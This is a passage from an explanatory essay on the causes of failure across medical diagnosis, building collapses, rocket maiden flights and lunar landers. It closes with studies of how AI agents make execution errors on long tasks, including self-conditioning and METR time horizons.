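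The researchers sorted the causes into three groups. *No-fault* causes include a disease that appears in an unusual way or a patient who misleads the doctor. *System-related* causes include poor communication and inefficient procedures. *Cognitive* causes are faults in the doctor's own knowledge, data-gathering or thinking. Seven of the 100 cases had only no-fault causes. In the other 93, the researchers found 548 separate system-related or cognitive factors, nearly six per case. System-related factors contributed to 65 of the 100 cases and cognitive factors to 74.

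Faulty knowledge made up only about 3 percent of the cognitive factors. Most of these factors were faulty synthesis, in which the doctor had findings that pointed to the right diagnosis but put them together wrongly. The most common single fault was *premature closure*, which means settling on a diagnosis and no longer considering reasonable alternatives.

The doctors in these cases were missing the right conclusion, a knowledge gap that reasoning could have closed. A study can therefore report that faulty knowledge is rare in medicine even though knowledge gaps, in this wider sense, are common.

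Some of these faults may have been slips instead. A doctor who knows she should consider alternatives, and usually does, makes an execution error when she is tired and forgets. Medical records can't show whether she would have got the same case right a week later.

Later studies have not settled the proportions. In 2010 a Dutch team led by Laura Zwaan reviewed nearly 8,000 hospital records and named knowledge-based mistakes and problems in passing on information as the main causes of harmful diagnostic errors. This seems to be the opposite of the earlier result, probably partly because the term "knowledge-based mistake" covers more than missing knowledge. In Reason's classification, it means a mistake people make while working out an unfamiliar problem, which can come from bad reasoning as well as ignorance.

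Andrew Auerbach and colleagues (2024) studied 2,428 patients who had died in hospital or been moved to intensive care, and found diagnostic errors in 23 percent. They also examined the patients without errors, so they could check which faults were more common when the diagnosis went wrong. Problems in assessing the patient and problems in ordering or interpreting tests stood out. Better reasoning might be enough to correct a misread test, but only observation can supply the information missing when nobody ordered one.

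### Why coders find so much missing knowledge

The people who code failures know how things turned out. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1970s paper, Fischhoff (2003) found that people who were told an event had happened rated it as having been more likely, whether or not it had happened. They also changed their view of which facts were relevant. A coder who knows that a crack led to a collapse will therefore tend to think that the crack was an obvious warning, and that the engineer lacked knowledge he could easily have had.

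Terwel and colleagues found at least 168 newspaper cases in which physical signs, such as cracks or sagging, appeared before the full damage occurred. They interpreted this cautiously because many cracks are normal in a structure. They also warned against blaming factors such as time pressure or a tight budget without knowing how often these occur in successful projects.

Assigning blame has the same effect. In 2003, five balconies collapsed at a new apartment building in Maastricht, killing two people. Designers had moved a supporting column towards the edge of the balcony slabs for appearance, and the lowest slab had been made thinner to save money. That slab cracked during construction. A steel support seemed to solve the problem, but its connections were inadequate. This looks a lot like Clausewitz's small incidents adding up, but a criminal court had to decide who was responsible. It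 fined the engineer of record €22,500 for not checking the detail adequately and not investigating further after the cracks appeared, and it acquitted the main contractor.

An arbitrator also has to decide between two parties, and people have little reason to start a case if they think nobody was at fault. Insurance files may have a similar slant. So the two sources with the most careful investigations probably include too few cases of plain bad luck.

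The counts also depend on who assigns the causes. Duckenfield had spent over 40 years as a structural designer and had never worked for a contractor. For his master's thesis, he interviewed senior engineers and analysed 32 failures and near misses. Most of the engineers were designers, and he knew almost all of them well. He attributed about 60 percent of the blame to contractors and 40 percent to designers. He had expected designers to get more of the blame, and he wondered whether he and his colleagues were more willing to report other people's mistakes. He suggested that an experienced contractor should repeat the study by interviewing contractors.

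He found no new type of failure, and existing theory could explain all 32 cases. That supports the knowledge view, because somebody in the profession already understood what went wrong. But he had chosen the cases from a longer list partly because they taught interesting lessons, and a collapse caused by pure chance teaches few. His method could also hardly have identified bad luck as a cause, because his eight categories include lack of understanding, poor communication and failure to follow the drawings, but none for luck.

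Even fair coders would disagree about percentages when a failure has several causes. In the study by Graber and his colleagues, 28 cases had cognitive factors but no system-related ones, 19 had the reverse, and 46 had both. Someone who had to name one main cause for each case could attribute anything from 28 to 74 percent of the errors to the doctors' thinking, depending on how they classified the 46. If an error needed both causes to happen, fixing either one would have prevented it, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause.

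### How much of it is friction

The air combat figures give no useful split between friction and missing knowledge, because the split depends on how friction is defined. All of the 81 percent is friction by Watts's definition, but most of it could be missing knowledge if friction is defined more narrowly. The Dutch lists don't give a split either, because they group slips and ignorance together as human error.

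In the Swiss table, forgetfulness, error and objectively unknown situations add up to 20 percent of engineers' faults. Counting every ambiguous fault as friction raises the total to 48 percent. If these third-hand figures are right, friction might account for roughly a fifth to a half of the faults. In medicine, 7 of Graber's 100 cases had only no-fault causes, which is about the minimum share for friction. The true share is probably a good deal higher, since many system-related faults, such as a lost message, are also friction.

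Another reason these figures probably understate friction in buildings is that engineers have already allowed for much of it. They design structures to withstand ordinary variation in loads and materials, and Terwel and colleagues point out that real structures are usually stronger than the calculations suggest. From three deaths in 17 years of newspaper reports, they estimate a Dutch resident's risk of dying in a structural failure at home at about one in 90 million a year. A weak batch of concrete or a heavy snowfall often does no harm, so it never enters a database of failures, while a mistake large enough to use up the whole safety margin is recorded. A fighter pilot has much less margin, since a single unseen missile can bring down the aircraft.

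## Why first rocket flights and first Moon landings failed

Rockets fly with little safety margin, since extra metal reduces the payload. Their failures are better documented than most, because a rocket transmits measurements until it breaks up and its customers want an explanation. A first flight is a good example of a capable team attempting something new to them.

### How often maiden flights fail

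In March 2025 the first Spectrum, a new German rocket, fell into the sea off Norway about half a minute after lift-off. Slingshot, a company that keeps a launch database, reported in *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* that this was not unusual. Of 40 new rockets since 2010, 18 (45 percent) failed on their first flight. Seven of 26 failed on their second flight, and 1 of 18 on their third. By comparison, Slingshot's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* lists eight failures in 259 orbital launches of all kinds in 2024, about 3 percent.

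An older count gives nearly the same figure. The Space Review's *First flight facts* covers 29 new rockets that first flew between January 1980 and March 2002. Of those first flights, 14 failed (48 percent), compared with about 6 percent of all launches since 1980. "New" here means not directly derived from an existing rocket, and "failure" includes leaving a satellite in a poor orbit. Experienced companies failed on 33 percent of their first flights and novices on 73 percent, which works out to 6 of 18 and 8 of 11.

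Other definitions give much lower rates. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, found only 15 failures in 151 first and second flights (10 percent). But they counted only American developers with at least five successful launches, and treated an existing rocket with a new upper stage or a different set of boosters as a new vehicle. Their figure is a reasonable guide for an established company that modifies a proven rocket. For a rocket that is new in most respects, 45 to 48 percent is a better estimate, and the rate for a new company is probably higher.

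These samples are small enough to mislead. Seradata's *Analysis and Data*, an earlier count from the same database as Slingshot's, found that 50 percent of brand-new rockets since 1990 had failed on their first flight. Because only three of the ten since 2000 had failed, it suggested that new rockets were becoming more reliable. If the true rate were still 50 percent, three or fewer failures in ten would happen about one time in six. The later figure of 45 percent suggests that the improvement was mostly luck.

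### Design, workmanship and procedure

In *Mission Success of U.S. Launch Vehicle Flights from a Propulsion Stage-based Perspective*, NASA researchers Go, Lawrence and colleagues (2017) examined 795 American launches from 1980 to 2015, not only first flights, and found 52 with errors serious enough to misplace or damage a payload. They attributed 48 percent of these to process, 35 percent to design and 6 percent to weather, and could not classify the other 11 percent.

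A failure counted as process if the investigators mainly recommended changing a procedure, and as design if they mainly recommended changing the rocket. The classes therefore record the remedy and may be a poor guide to what anyone knew beforehand. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 counts as weather, although engineers had warned the night before that its seals might not work in the cold.

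Schultz's master's thesis, *Spacecraft and Propulsion Technician Error* (2012), covers 31 failures in 610 American launches from 1984 to 2011. Schultz attributed 29 percent of the failures to workmanship, 26 percent to component failure, 23 percent to design, 13 percent to process, and the rest to more than one cause. Paul Cheng and Patrick Smith came close to the opposite conclusion in *Learning from Other People's Mistakes* (2007), an article for the Aerospace Corporation, which advises the US government on space systems. They studied US government satellite and launch failures from 1990 to 2006 and argued that poor workmanship was seldom to blame. They thought most of the losses came from simple engineering mistakes, such as mixing up units or overlooking a requirement.

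One of their cases can be seen both ways. In April 1999 the upper stages of a Titan IV failed to separate because technicians had wrapped insulating tape too tightly around a connector that had to pull apart. The technicians had followed their instructions, which told them to apply the tape "within 0.5 inches" of a flange and didn't mention that the connector had to come loose. They lacked a fact that the connector's designers had, and could have learned it by asking, so the failure came from a knowledge gap even though it looks like bad workmanship.

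Maiden flights seem to fail from design errors more often than later ones. Five of the 52 flights in the NASA study were the first of a new or largely new American rocket: Athena, Conestoga, Delta III, Falcon 1 and Super Strypi. Go and colleagues classify four as design errors and the last as unknown, for lack of information. In Schultz's data, all seven failures attributed to design alone involved organisations other than NASA and the US Air Force, most of which, he notes, had only recently begun launching. Six of the seven involved small rockets. The numbers are tiny, but the pattern is plausible, because a design mistake that destroys the first rocket rarely destroys later ones too.

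Many early failures also happen when the rocket separates from a stage or from its fairing, the shell that protects the payload. Such separations were involved in 6 of the 15 failures in Cross and Vesely's sample. Separation is hard to test realistically on the ground, where there is air, full gravity and no motion. Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, identify too little testing of the whole system together as a major root cause of launch failures. Their evidence is 54 cases that two of them chose and judged themselves, so it depends heavily on their experience.

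### Falcon 1

SpaceX, then a new company, lost its first three Falcon 1 rockets before the fourth reached orbit. The first flew from Omelek, a small Pacific island, on 24 March 2006. According to Go and colleagues, kerosene began leaking about 400 seconds before launch, when valves opened to let fuel flow towards the engine. The engine ignited the kerosene at lift-off. The fire damaged the helium system that held the valves open, and the engine shut down after 34 seconds.

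SpaceX announced the next day that a fuel leak "of currently unknown origin" had caused the fire, according to Space Daily's *Musk Vows To Launch Falcon 1 Again Within Six Months*. Elon Musk, the company's founder, then said somebody had failed to secure a fitting, which Discover's *SpaceX Down but Not Out After Failure of Falcon 1* paraphrased as "bad luck". In July, under four months later, a review board led by DARPA, the US military research agency that had sponsored the flight, cleared the technicians and changed the official cause from an execution error to a breakdown. It concluded that a small aluminium nut had cracked from corrosion below the surface, invisible to the naked eye, according to *Falcon 1 Failure Traced to a Busted Nut*.

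By the three-class test, the crack in that nut was friction, but choosing aluminium may have been a knowledge gap. Engineers knew that some aluminium alloys corrode in salty air, and the rocket stood on an island. According to an article in The Space Review, the builders of the Atlas missile had switched from aluminium tubing to stainless steel in the 1950s, as SpaceX did after this flight. The Atlas engineers switched because of heat from the engine, not corrosion, so following their example would have saved Falcon 1 only by coincidence. Noticing the leak was perhaps the best chance to prevent the loss, because it began more than six minutes before lift-off. SpaceX later increased the number of automatic pre-launch checks thirtyfold.

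The second rocket, launched on 21 March 2007, failed during the second stage's flight. Somebody had loaded the wrong file onto the first stage's engine computer, so the engine burned fuel and oxygen in slightly wrong proportions and the rocket flew lower than planned. The stages therefore separated in thicker air, which made them rotate, and the first stage bumped the second stage's engine. The steering overcorrected. Liquid oxygen began to slosh in its tank, the swaying grew, and the stage started to roll. The roll threw the propellant outwards, away from the openings that fed the engine, and the engine went out.

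Go and colleagues classify this as a process failure, presumably because of the file. Loading it was an execution error, but the sloshing was due to a knowledge gap. Rocket engineers had understood slosh for decades and usually controlled it with baffles, plates inside the tank that break up the motion. SpaceX had simulated slosh before the flight and decided baffles were unnecessary, but the simulations did not include a bump at separation. Better reasoning might have led SpaceX to include one, but only if someone had thought of the possibility. SpaceX put baffles in the second-stage tanks of later rockets.

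On 3 August 2008, the third rocket failed because its new engine kept pushing slightly after shutdown. The engine circulated fuel around its chamber to cool it, and a little of that fuel evaporated after the engine shut down, producing some thrust. A pause of 1.5 seconds before separation had been long enough with the old engine, which stopped pushing almost immediately, but this time the first stage caught up with the second and hit it. SpaceX had tested the new engine at sea level, where the pressure of the surrounding air masked the small thrust.

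This was mainly a gap that reasoning could have closed. SpaceX's engineers knew that the engine held leftover fuel and that there would be almost no air at separation, and they could have inferred the extra thrust from these two facts. A test in a vacuum would also have shown it, but someone would first have had to think the test worth running. SpaceX fixed the problem simply by waiting longer before separating the stages. The fourth Falcon 1 reached orbit on 28 September 2008, eight weeks after the third failed.

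A flight can only expose faults in the parts of the plan it reaches. The first flight lost its engine after 34 seconds, so it could not expose faults in the second stage, and the third flight had a fault that the first two did not. Suppose a new rocket has three hidden faults, each with an independent 50% chance of destroying a flight. Its first flight has a one in eight chance of success. If investigators find and repair one fault after a failure, the next flight still has only a one in four chance.

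### Ariane 5

On its maiden flight on 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 veered off course and destroyed itself after 37 seconds. Yet its builders had long experience, and its predecessors had done well. European Spaceflight lists only one other Ariane generation that failed on its debut, Ariane 2, which lost a satellite because of an igniter problem.

Cheng and Smith describe the cause. The guidance software still contained a routine from Ariane 4 that the new rocket did not need. Ariane 5 flew a different path, and the routine produced a number too large for the software to handle. The system had been designed on the assumption that any error meant faulty hardware, so it shut down the active unit and switched to the backup, which ran the same software and stopped for the same reason. (This was a common-cause failure, so a third identical unit would not have helped.)

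The official inquiry, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, found that nobody had tested the guidance unit against Ariane 5's own trajectory, and that doing so would have exposed the fault. Among the early rocket flights, this is the clearest case where reasoning could have supplied the missing knowledge, because the trajectory and the largest number the software could hold were both on file. No hardware broke, and finding the fault required no new physics, but the people who knew the trajectory and the people who knew the old code had to realise that they should compare the two.

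Sometimes the missing knowledge already exists elsewhere in the industry. On Athena's maiden flight in August 1995, the rocket dumped used hydraulic oil overboard, the exhaust ignited it, and the fire damaged a steering cable. Cheng and Smith report that a European rocket, Maxus, had already crashed this way, and that several other programmes had redesigned their drains or protected their cables as a result. Athena's builders did neither. Electricity also arced in a power supply that had passed tests only for use in aircraft, which would have destroyed the rocket even without the fire.

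An analyst who compiled a failure database for the US Air Force says this sort of repetition is normal. He writes in The Space Review's *Launch failures* that for about 20 years from 1987, engineers were only "discovering new ways to repeat old failure causes." If he is right, somebody already knew the general cause of most launch failures, so in principle those failures were knowledge gaps. However, hindsight makes it easier to match a new failure to an old one, and a team can't study every past rocket accident.

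### Twelve attempts to land on the Moon

A lunar lander is even harder to test than a rocket. It weighs six times as much on Earth as on the Moon, and its engines would fire into air instead of a vacuum. A team usually waits years for another chance. The table covers the robotic landers that reached lunar orbit and tried to land between April 2019 and June 2025. It includes Luna 25, which crashed while preparing to descend, but not Peregrine, an American lander that lost its propellant soon after launch in January 2024 and never got near the Moon. The table lists the causes that the companies and agencies gave.

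| Date | Lander | First try? | Outcome | Stated cause | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Beresheet (SpaceIL, Israel) | Yes | Crashed | A motion sensor failed, and a command to restart it led to an engine shutdown | Breakdown, then a knowledge gap |
| September 2019 | Vikram, on Chandrayaan-2 (India) | Yes | Crashed | Engines pushed harder than expected, and the software could not correct the error fast enough | Knowledge gap |
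| December 2020 | Chang'e 5 (China) | No, third | Landed | – | – |
| April 2023 | Hakuto-R 1 (ispace, Japan) | Yes | Crashed | Software rejected a correct height reading | Gap closable by reasoning |
| August 2023 | Luna 25 (Russia) | First since 1976 | Crashed | An engine burned too long because a control unit had not switched on its accelerometers | Unclear |
| August 2023 | Chandrayaan-3 (India) | No, second | Landed | – | – |
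| January 2024 | SLIM (Japan's space agency) | Yes | Landed nose down, but worked | One of two main engines lost its nozzle shortly before landing | Breakdown |
| February 2024 | Odysseus (Intuitive Machines, US) | Yes | Tipped over, but sent data | Nobody had unlocked the laser rangefinders before launch | Execution error |
| June 2024 | Chang'e 6 (China) | No, fourth | Landed | – | – |
| March 2025 | Blue Ghost (Firefly, US) | Yes | Landed | – | – |
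| March 2025 | Athena (Intuitive Machines, US) | No, second | Tipped over and soon lost power | Noisy laser readings, and craters that were hard to recognise in low polar light | Mostly closable by observation |
| June 2025 | Resilience (ispace, Japan) | No, second | Crashed | The laser rangefinder gave usable readings too late | Unclear |

Of seven first attempts at a Moon landing, one went fully to plan, two landers ended up in the wrong position but still worked for a time, and four crashed. Of five later attempts, three succeeded. Two of those successes were Chinese, and China had no landing failure to learn from because its first attempt, in 2013, had succeeded.

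Some of these classes are guesses, because India and Russia have explained their crashes in public but have not published full investigation reports. The Russian spacecraft's accelerometers stayed off because of the order in which the control unit handled its commands. The cause could have been a slip in writing one set of commands or a misunderstanding of how the unit worked. Beresheet clearly belongs to two classes. The sensor's failure was friction, but the controllers also did not know that restarting it at that moment would set off a chain of computer resets and stop the engine. They could perhaps have learned that by rehearsing the command on a ground copy.

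The first Hakuto-R failed in much the same way as Ariane 5. As the lander passed over the rim of a crater, the ground below it dropped by about three kilometres. Its radar measured this correctly, but the software was designed to reject any reading that differed too much from its own estimate, and it stopped using the radar from then on. The software's altitude estimate reached zero while the lander was still about five kilometres up. The lander hovered until its fuel ran out, then fell. The company had moved the landing site after settling the design, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new approach. Maps of that terrain were available, so the company could have found the drop before the flight.

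The failure of Odysseus came closest to being a pure slip. Its laser rangefinders had a physical safety lock to protect people's eyes on the ground, and workers left it on. Controllers discovered this only when the lander was already orbiting the Moon. They hurriedly changed the software to use an experimental NASA instrument that happened to be on board, but the change was incomplete. As a result, the lander came down without direct measurements of its height, broke a leg and tipped over.

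### What teams learned between attempts

A team may do better after a failure because it has learned something new, or because practice has made its people less likely to slip. If practice matters more, successful flights should help about as much as failures, and reliability should improve gradually. If new knowledge matters more, reliability should improve after someone finds the cause of a failure, and no amount of practice should fix a fault that nobody has identified.

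The taped connector on the Titan IV suggests that preventing some failures takes new knowledge as well as practice. After the 1999 failure, engineers reviewed measurements from earlier flights of the same upper stage and found that the connector had jammed every time. On seven of those flights, it separated only because the stages jerked it loose. The people who wrapped the tape had plenty of practice, but the successful flights gave them no reason to change their method.

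A failure can recur if investigators miss its cause. In April 1991 an Atlas I was lost because air leaked in through a faulty valve during the climb and froze in a pump, which kept an upper-stage engine from starting. Another Atlas I was lost the same way in August 1992. By contrast, none of Falcon 1's three failures recurred, and SpaceX made a specific change after each one.

Slingshot's list allows a rough test of whether teams learn from a failed first flight. Of the 18 rockets that failed on their maiden flight, 13 had flown again by early 2025, and 5 of those failed a second time. Of the 13 that succeeded first and flew again, 2 failed on the second flight. (One of the five repeat failures looks like a mistake in the list, since the second orbital attempt by Japan's SS-520 put its satellite into orbit in 2018.) Eight successes in 13, or 62 percent, is hardly better than the 55 percent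 of maiden flights that succeed, so these numbers alone don't show that the teams learned anything from their first failure.

Of the nine rockets that failed on their first flight and went on to a third, only one failed on the third. If each still had a 45 percent chance of failure, a result that good would happen only about one time in 26. But part of the improvement comes from weak teams running out of money after one or two failures and never reaching a third flight. The Space Review made the same point about novice companies, whose failure rate fell from 73 percent on first flights to 57 percent on second flights and 33 percent on third flights.

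Its figures for experienced companies fit the practice explanation badly. These companies failed on 33 percent of first flights and 38 percent of second flights. There were too few rockets for the small rise to mean anything, but there is no sign that the practice gained on the first flight helped with the second. Experience from before the first flight does seem to help a great deal, since experienced companies failed less than half as often as novices. That could be due to either practice or knowledge, because an old company has both trained workers and a long list of things that have gone wrong.

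Go and colleagues found that process errors and design errors both occurred at a fairly constant rate from 1980 to 2015, which is further evidence that practice does not always reduce errors. They think this was probably because builders kept changing their rockets, so later members of a family were in effect new vehicles. The Aerospace Corporation (2019) nonetheless calls experience with a family of rockets one of the most important influences on reliability, based on more than 800 American and European launches. Its explanation combines the two accounts, since it says reliability grows when people operate or test a system and then find and correct its defects.

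Cross and Vesely treat good preparation as a substitute for flights. They estimate that a hypothetical new rocket has a 13 percent chance of failing on its first flight and about a 1 percent chance after ten flights without a failure. They suggest that a checking programme that found and fixed every hidden defect before the first flight would be worth about ten flights. They assumed this figure for their model rather than measuring it, and they warn that new technology may fail in ways nobody has seen. Williams and colleagues give another reason for caution, showing that even studies made a dozen years after the space shuttle's first flight put its risk several times too low.

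Only three teams had a bad first Moon landing and tried again within the period. India's second attempt, Chandrayaan-3, succeeded. Its engineers corrected the software, but they also enlarged the target area from about 500 metres square to roughly 4 by 2.4 kilometres, carried more fuel, strengthened the legs and added a sensor to measure speed. The head of the Indian space agency described this as designing for failure instead of for success. Most of these changes added spare capacity, which might have let the lander survive faults that nobody had diagnosed, so we can't tell from its success how much the diagnosis helped.

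The other two teams fixed the original fault and then had trouble with a related one. Intuitive Machines made sure the lasers on Athena worked, but the lasers' readings were too noisy near the ground. ispace improved its software and simulations, but the rangefinder on Resilience delivered its measurements too late. Four of the eight flawed attempts in the table involved a lander without an accurate altitude reading. A team that has learned why its last altitude reading failed may still know little about the next instrument, especially if it has changed the hardware or the landing site.

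Firefly's record shows that a first attempt is weak evidence of a team's ability. Its lander, Blue Ghost, touched down upright on its first attempt, but its rocket, Alpha, failed on its first, second and fourth flights.

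## How AI agents fail when they are given the plan and the facts

After a rocket crash, investigators have to reconstruct what the team knew, whereas researchers testing an AI model can give it every fact it needs and tell it what to do at each step. Any remaining mistakes are execution errors. The models in these tests are large language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers turn them into *agents* by letting them act over many steps, for example by running programs or using websites.

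### A running sum

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind, in which each model was given a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn the researchers named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and state the new total. The model had nothing to plan, and the dictionary contained all the knowledge it needed. In the first experiment it also had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

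All but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models, fell below 50 percent task accuracy within 15 turns, so more than half of its runs contained at least one mistake by then. A model that was right 95.5 percent of the time at every turn would also fall to about 50 percent after 15 turns. Since Qwen3-32B started almost perfect, its accuracy per turn must have dropped as it went on.

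When the researchers tested looking up numbers and adding them separately, models did both almost perfectly over long stretches. Accuracy fell slowly when a model had to keep a running total of numbers it was given directly, and faster when it also had to look the numbers up. This resembles, on a small scale, Clausewitz's complaint that the simplest thing is difficult. Larger models lasted for more turns, even though the task didn't require any extra knowledge they might have had.

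### Mistakes that breed mistakes

Sinha and colleagues scored a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its last total, even if that total was wrong. Mistakes carried forward therefore do not fully explain the falling accuracy. The models might also have done worse because the conversation had grown long, or because it contained their own errors.

To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Unlike people, who usually improve with practice, models did somewhat worse than at the start even when the record had no errors, though the largest ones hardly declined. More errors in the record lowered accuracy further, and here model size didn't help. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*. They attribute it to training, which teaches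 a language model to continue a text in the most probable way, and the most probable continuation of a list of wrong answers may be another wrong answer.

*Reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer, did not show the effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did just as well at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded success at the task, or because the software deletes their old reasoning, so they start each turn afresh. Asking ordinary models to think step by step did not remove the effect. Deleting old turns from the record helped, but only because this task requires just the latest total from earlier turns.

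Reasoning also allowed models to do far more in a single turn. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues gave each model a whole list of words at once and searched for the longest list it could sum correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without reasoning, even the very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could sum no more than six words. With reasoning, the longest list was 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, and 2,176 for OpenAI's GPT-5. If GPT-5 was equally accurate at every step, it made about one mistake per 10,000 steps. The test did not measure how GPT-5 would do over 2,000 separate turns.

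Newer models still depend on written reasoning. Without it, GPT-5.5 is right only half the time on questions that take people roughly three minutes, according to *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which used 43 benchmarks from different fields.

Adding up numbers is an artificial task, so Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' notes on failed runs in three more realistic tests. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20 percent of the failures in GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33 percent in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48 percent in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores. These figures are uncertain because they count cases in which an agent noticed a failure but blamed the wrong cause, which is closer to a knowledge gap that reasoning could have closed than to an execution error.

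### From accuracy to horizon length

A model's *horizon length* is the number of steps at which its chance of finishing without a mistake falls to some chosen level s. As with any plan of many steps, a model with accuracy p per step completes H steps with probability pᴴ. Setting this equal to s and solving for H gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

If the required chance of success, s, is 50 percent, a model that is 99 percent accurate per step has a horizon of about 69 steps. At 99.9 percent accuracy, the horizon is about 693 steps. On a test of single steps, this improvement is less than one percentage point, and Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. The horizon also depends on how reliable the user needs the model to be. At 99 percent accuracy per step, it falls from 69 steps to 22 if the required chance of success rises to 80 percent.

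The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the agent never repairs a mistake, and both assumptions are often wrong. Self-conditioning lowers accuracy during the task, so the real horizon is shorter than first-step accuracy implies. The ability to correct mistakes lengthens the horizon. The researchers scored the running sum so that any mistake spoiled the run, but an agent that writes a faulty program can often run it, read the error message and fix the fault.

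The formula also treats all steps as equally hard. Suppose a model averages 99 percent accuracy over a task of 100 steps. If every step is equally likely to fail, the model has the 37 percent chance of success worked out earlier. If it always gets the same 99 steps right and the other one wrong, its average is still 99 percent, but it never completes the task.

### Steps that a model keeps getting wrong

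In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the rules and a winning strategy for two puzzles, and found a milder form of this pattern in one of them. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces on a row of squares have to change sides by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.

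Their simplest method for long solutions made each move a separate request that showed the model only the instructions and the current position. This rules out self-conditioning, because the model never sees its past mistakes, but it also prevents the model from noticing and repairing them.

In Tower of Hanoi, errors were fairly rare at every step. In Checkers Jumping, most steps were almost free of errors, but on a few the models were wrong more than half the time. For example, o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, tended to leave out one red piece when it wrote down a long row of them. Pushkin and Abbé also distinguished o4-mini's wrong moves from its mistakes in updating the board after choosing the right move. Most of its errors were wrong updates in Checkers Jumping and wrong moves in Tower of Hanoi, though the instructions contained the strategy for both games.

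A common remedy is to ask the model for the same step many times and take the majority answer. This works if the model is usually right. If it is right 60 percent of the time on a step, the majority of 33 independent answers is right about 88 percent of the time. But if it is right only 40 percent of the time and makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong, voting lowers its accuracy to about 12 percent.

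With 11 pieces on each side, o4-mini solved Checkers Jumping in 14 percent of runs when working one move at a time, and in 76 percent with voting. With 12 pieces, the success rates were 0 and 16 percent. Pushkin and Abbé then had the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, starting from both the current and previous positions, and took a vote among the predictions. This raised the success rate with 12 pieces to 56 percent, and the rate with 13 pieces was 76 percent.

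Looking ahead helps because a step can be hard from one starting point and easy from another. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, got its hardest step right half the time when it started at that step, 74 percent of the time when it started one step earlier, and every time when it started two steps earlier. But with 13 pieces, looking ahead made o4-mini write about 15 times as much text as going one move at a time.

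Errors on hard steps are difficult to classify as either friction or missing knowledge. When a model drops a red piece, it makes an execution error, because it has been given the rule and the position. But the error recurs at the same place, so anyone who tests the model can learn where to expect it. A user who relies on the model without testing it lacks that knowledge and can get it only by observation. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the pieces to prevent this error, though they did not try it. They also found that different models mostly struggle with different steps, so a second model might catch what the first one misses.

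### Does the risk change during a task?

For more realistic work, the best-known figures come from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the research organisation METR updates as it tests new models. METR gives agents over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. It estimates how long each takes a human expert, usually by paying people to do it. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. This length is the time a human expert would need for the task, not how long the agent can run.

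Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple explanation for METR's early results: an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human, so its success rate falls exponentially with task length. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be 32 percent as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The ratio is about 25 percent, which is close to the prediction given how noisy the data were. Ord thought this suggested that long tasks consist of many small ones, that failing any of them means failing the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

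People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would predict 6 percent success at 12 hours, but they succeeded over 20 percent of the time.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a curve that allowed the failure rate to rise or fall during a task. The rate fell for every AI model, and it fell more steeply for people. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and dropped the assumption that the rate is constant.

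But the new account may not be right either. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, points out that METR's curve compares different tasks and doesn't show how the risk of failure changes during a single one. Suppose that risk stays constant during each task, but half the tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and half have one of eight hours. Agents would then succeed at 58 percent of one-hour tasks and 36 percent of four-hour tasks. They would fail nearly all the harder four-hour tasks, so the easier ones would account for almost all their successes. Someone who assumed a single half-life would have predicted 12 percent success on the four-hour tasks, and might wrongly conclude that the risk falls as an agent works. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

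There is good evidence that tasks of similar length differ a lot in how reliably AI agents complete them. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Repeated runs also allow a better test of whether an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task. If it does, completing a one-hour task twice should be as hard as completing a similar two-hour task once. Zhao estimated from METR's data that, for the leading models, completing a one-hour task twice was typically only as hard as completing one task of about 80 to 85 minutes. On that estimate, the second hour of a two-hour task is harder than the first, as would happen if mistakes led to more mistakes.

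That would fit self-conditioning, but the evidence is weak. A two-hour task may simply be more than twice as hard for an agent as a one-hour task. The result also depends on statistical assumptions that nobody can check from these data. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, the result was no longer clear for any leading model in METR's newer data. Zhao, the sole author, relied heavily on AI assistants for the mathematics, code and text, but reports having checked the proofs and results personally. The paper makes a good case that METR's curve cannot show a falling failure rate, but a much weaker case that the rate rises.

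### Where reliability stands

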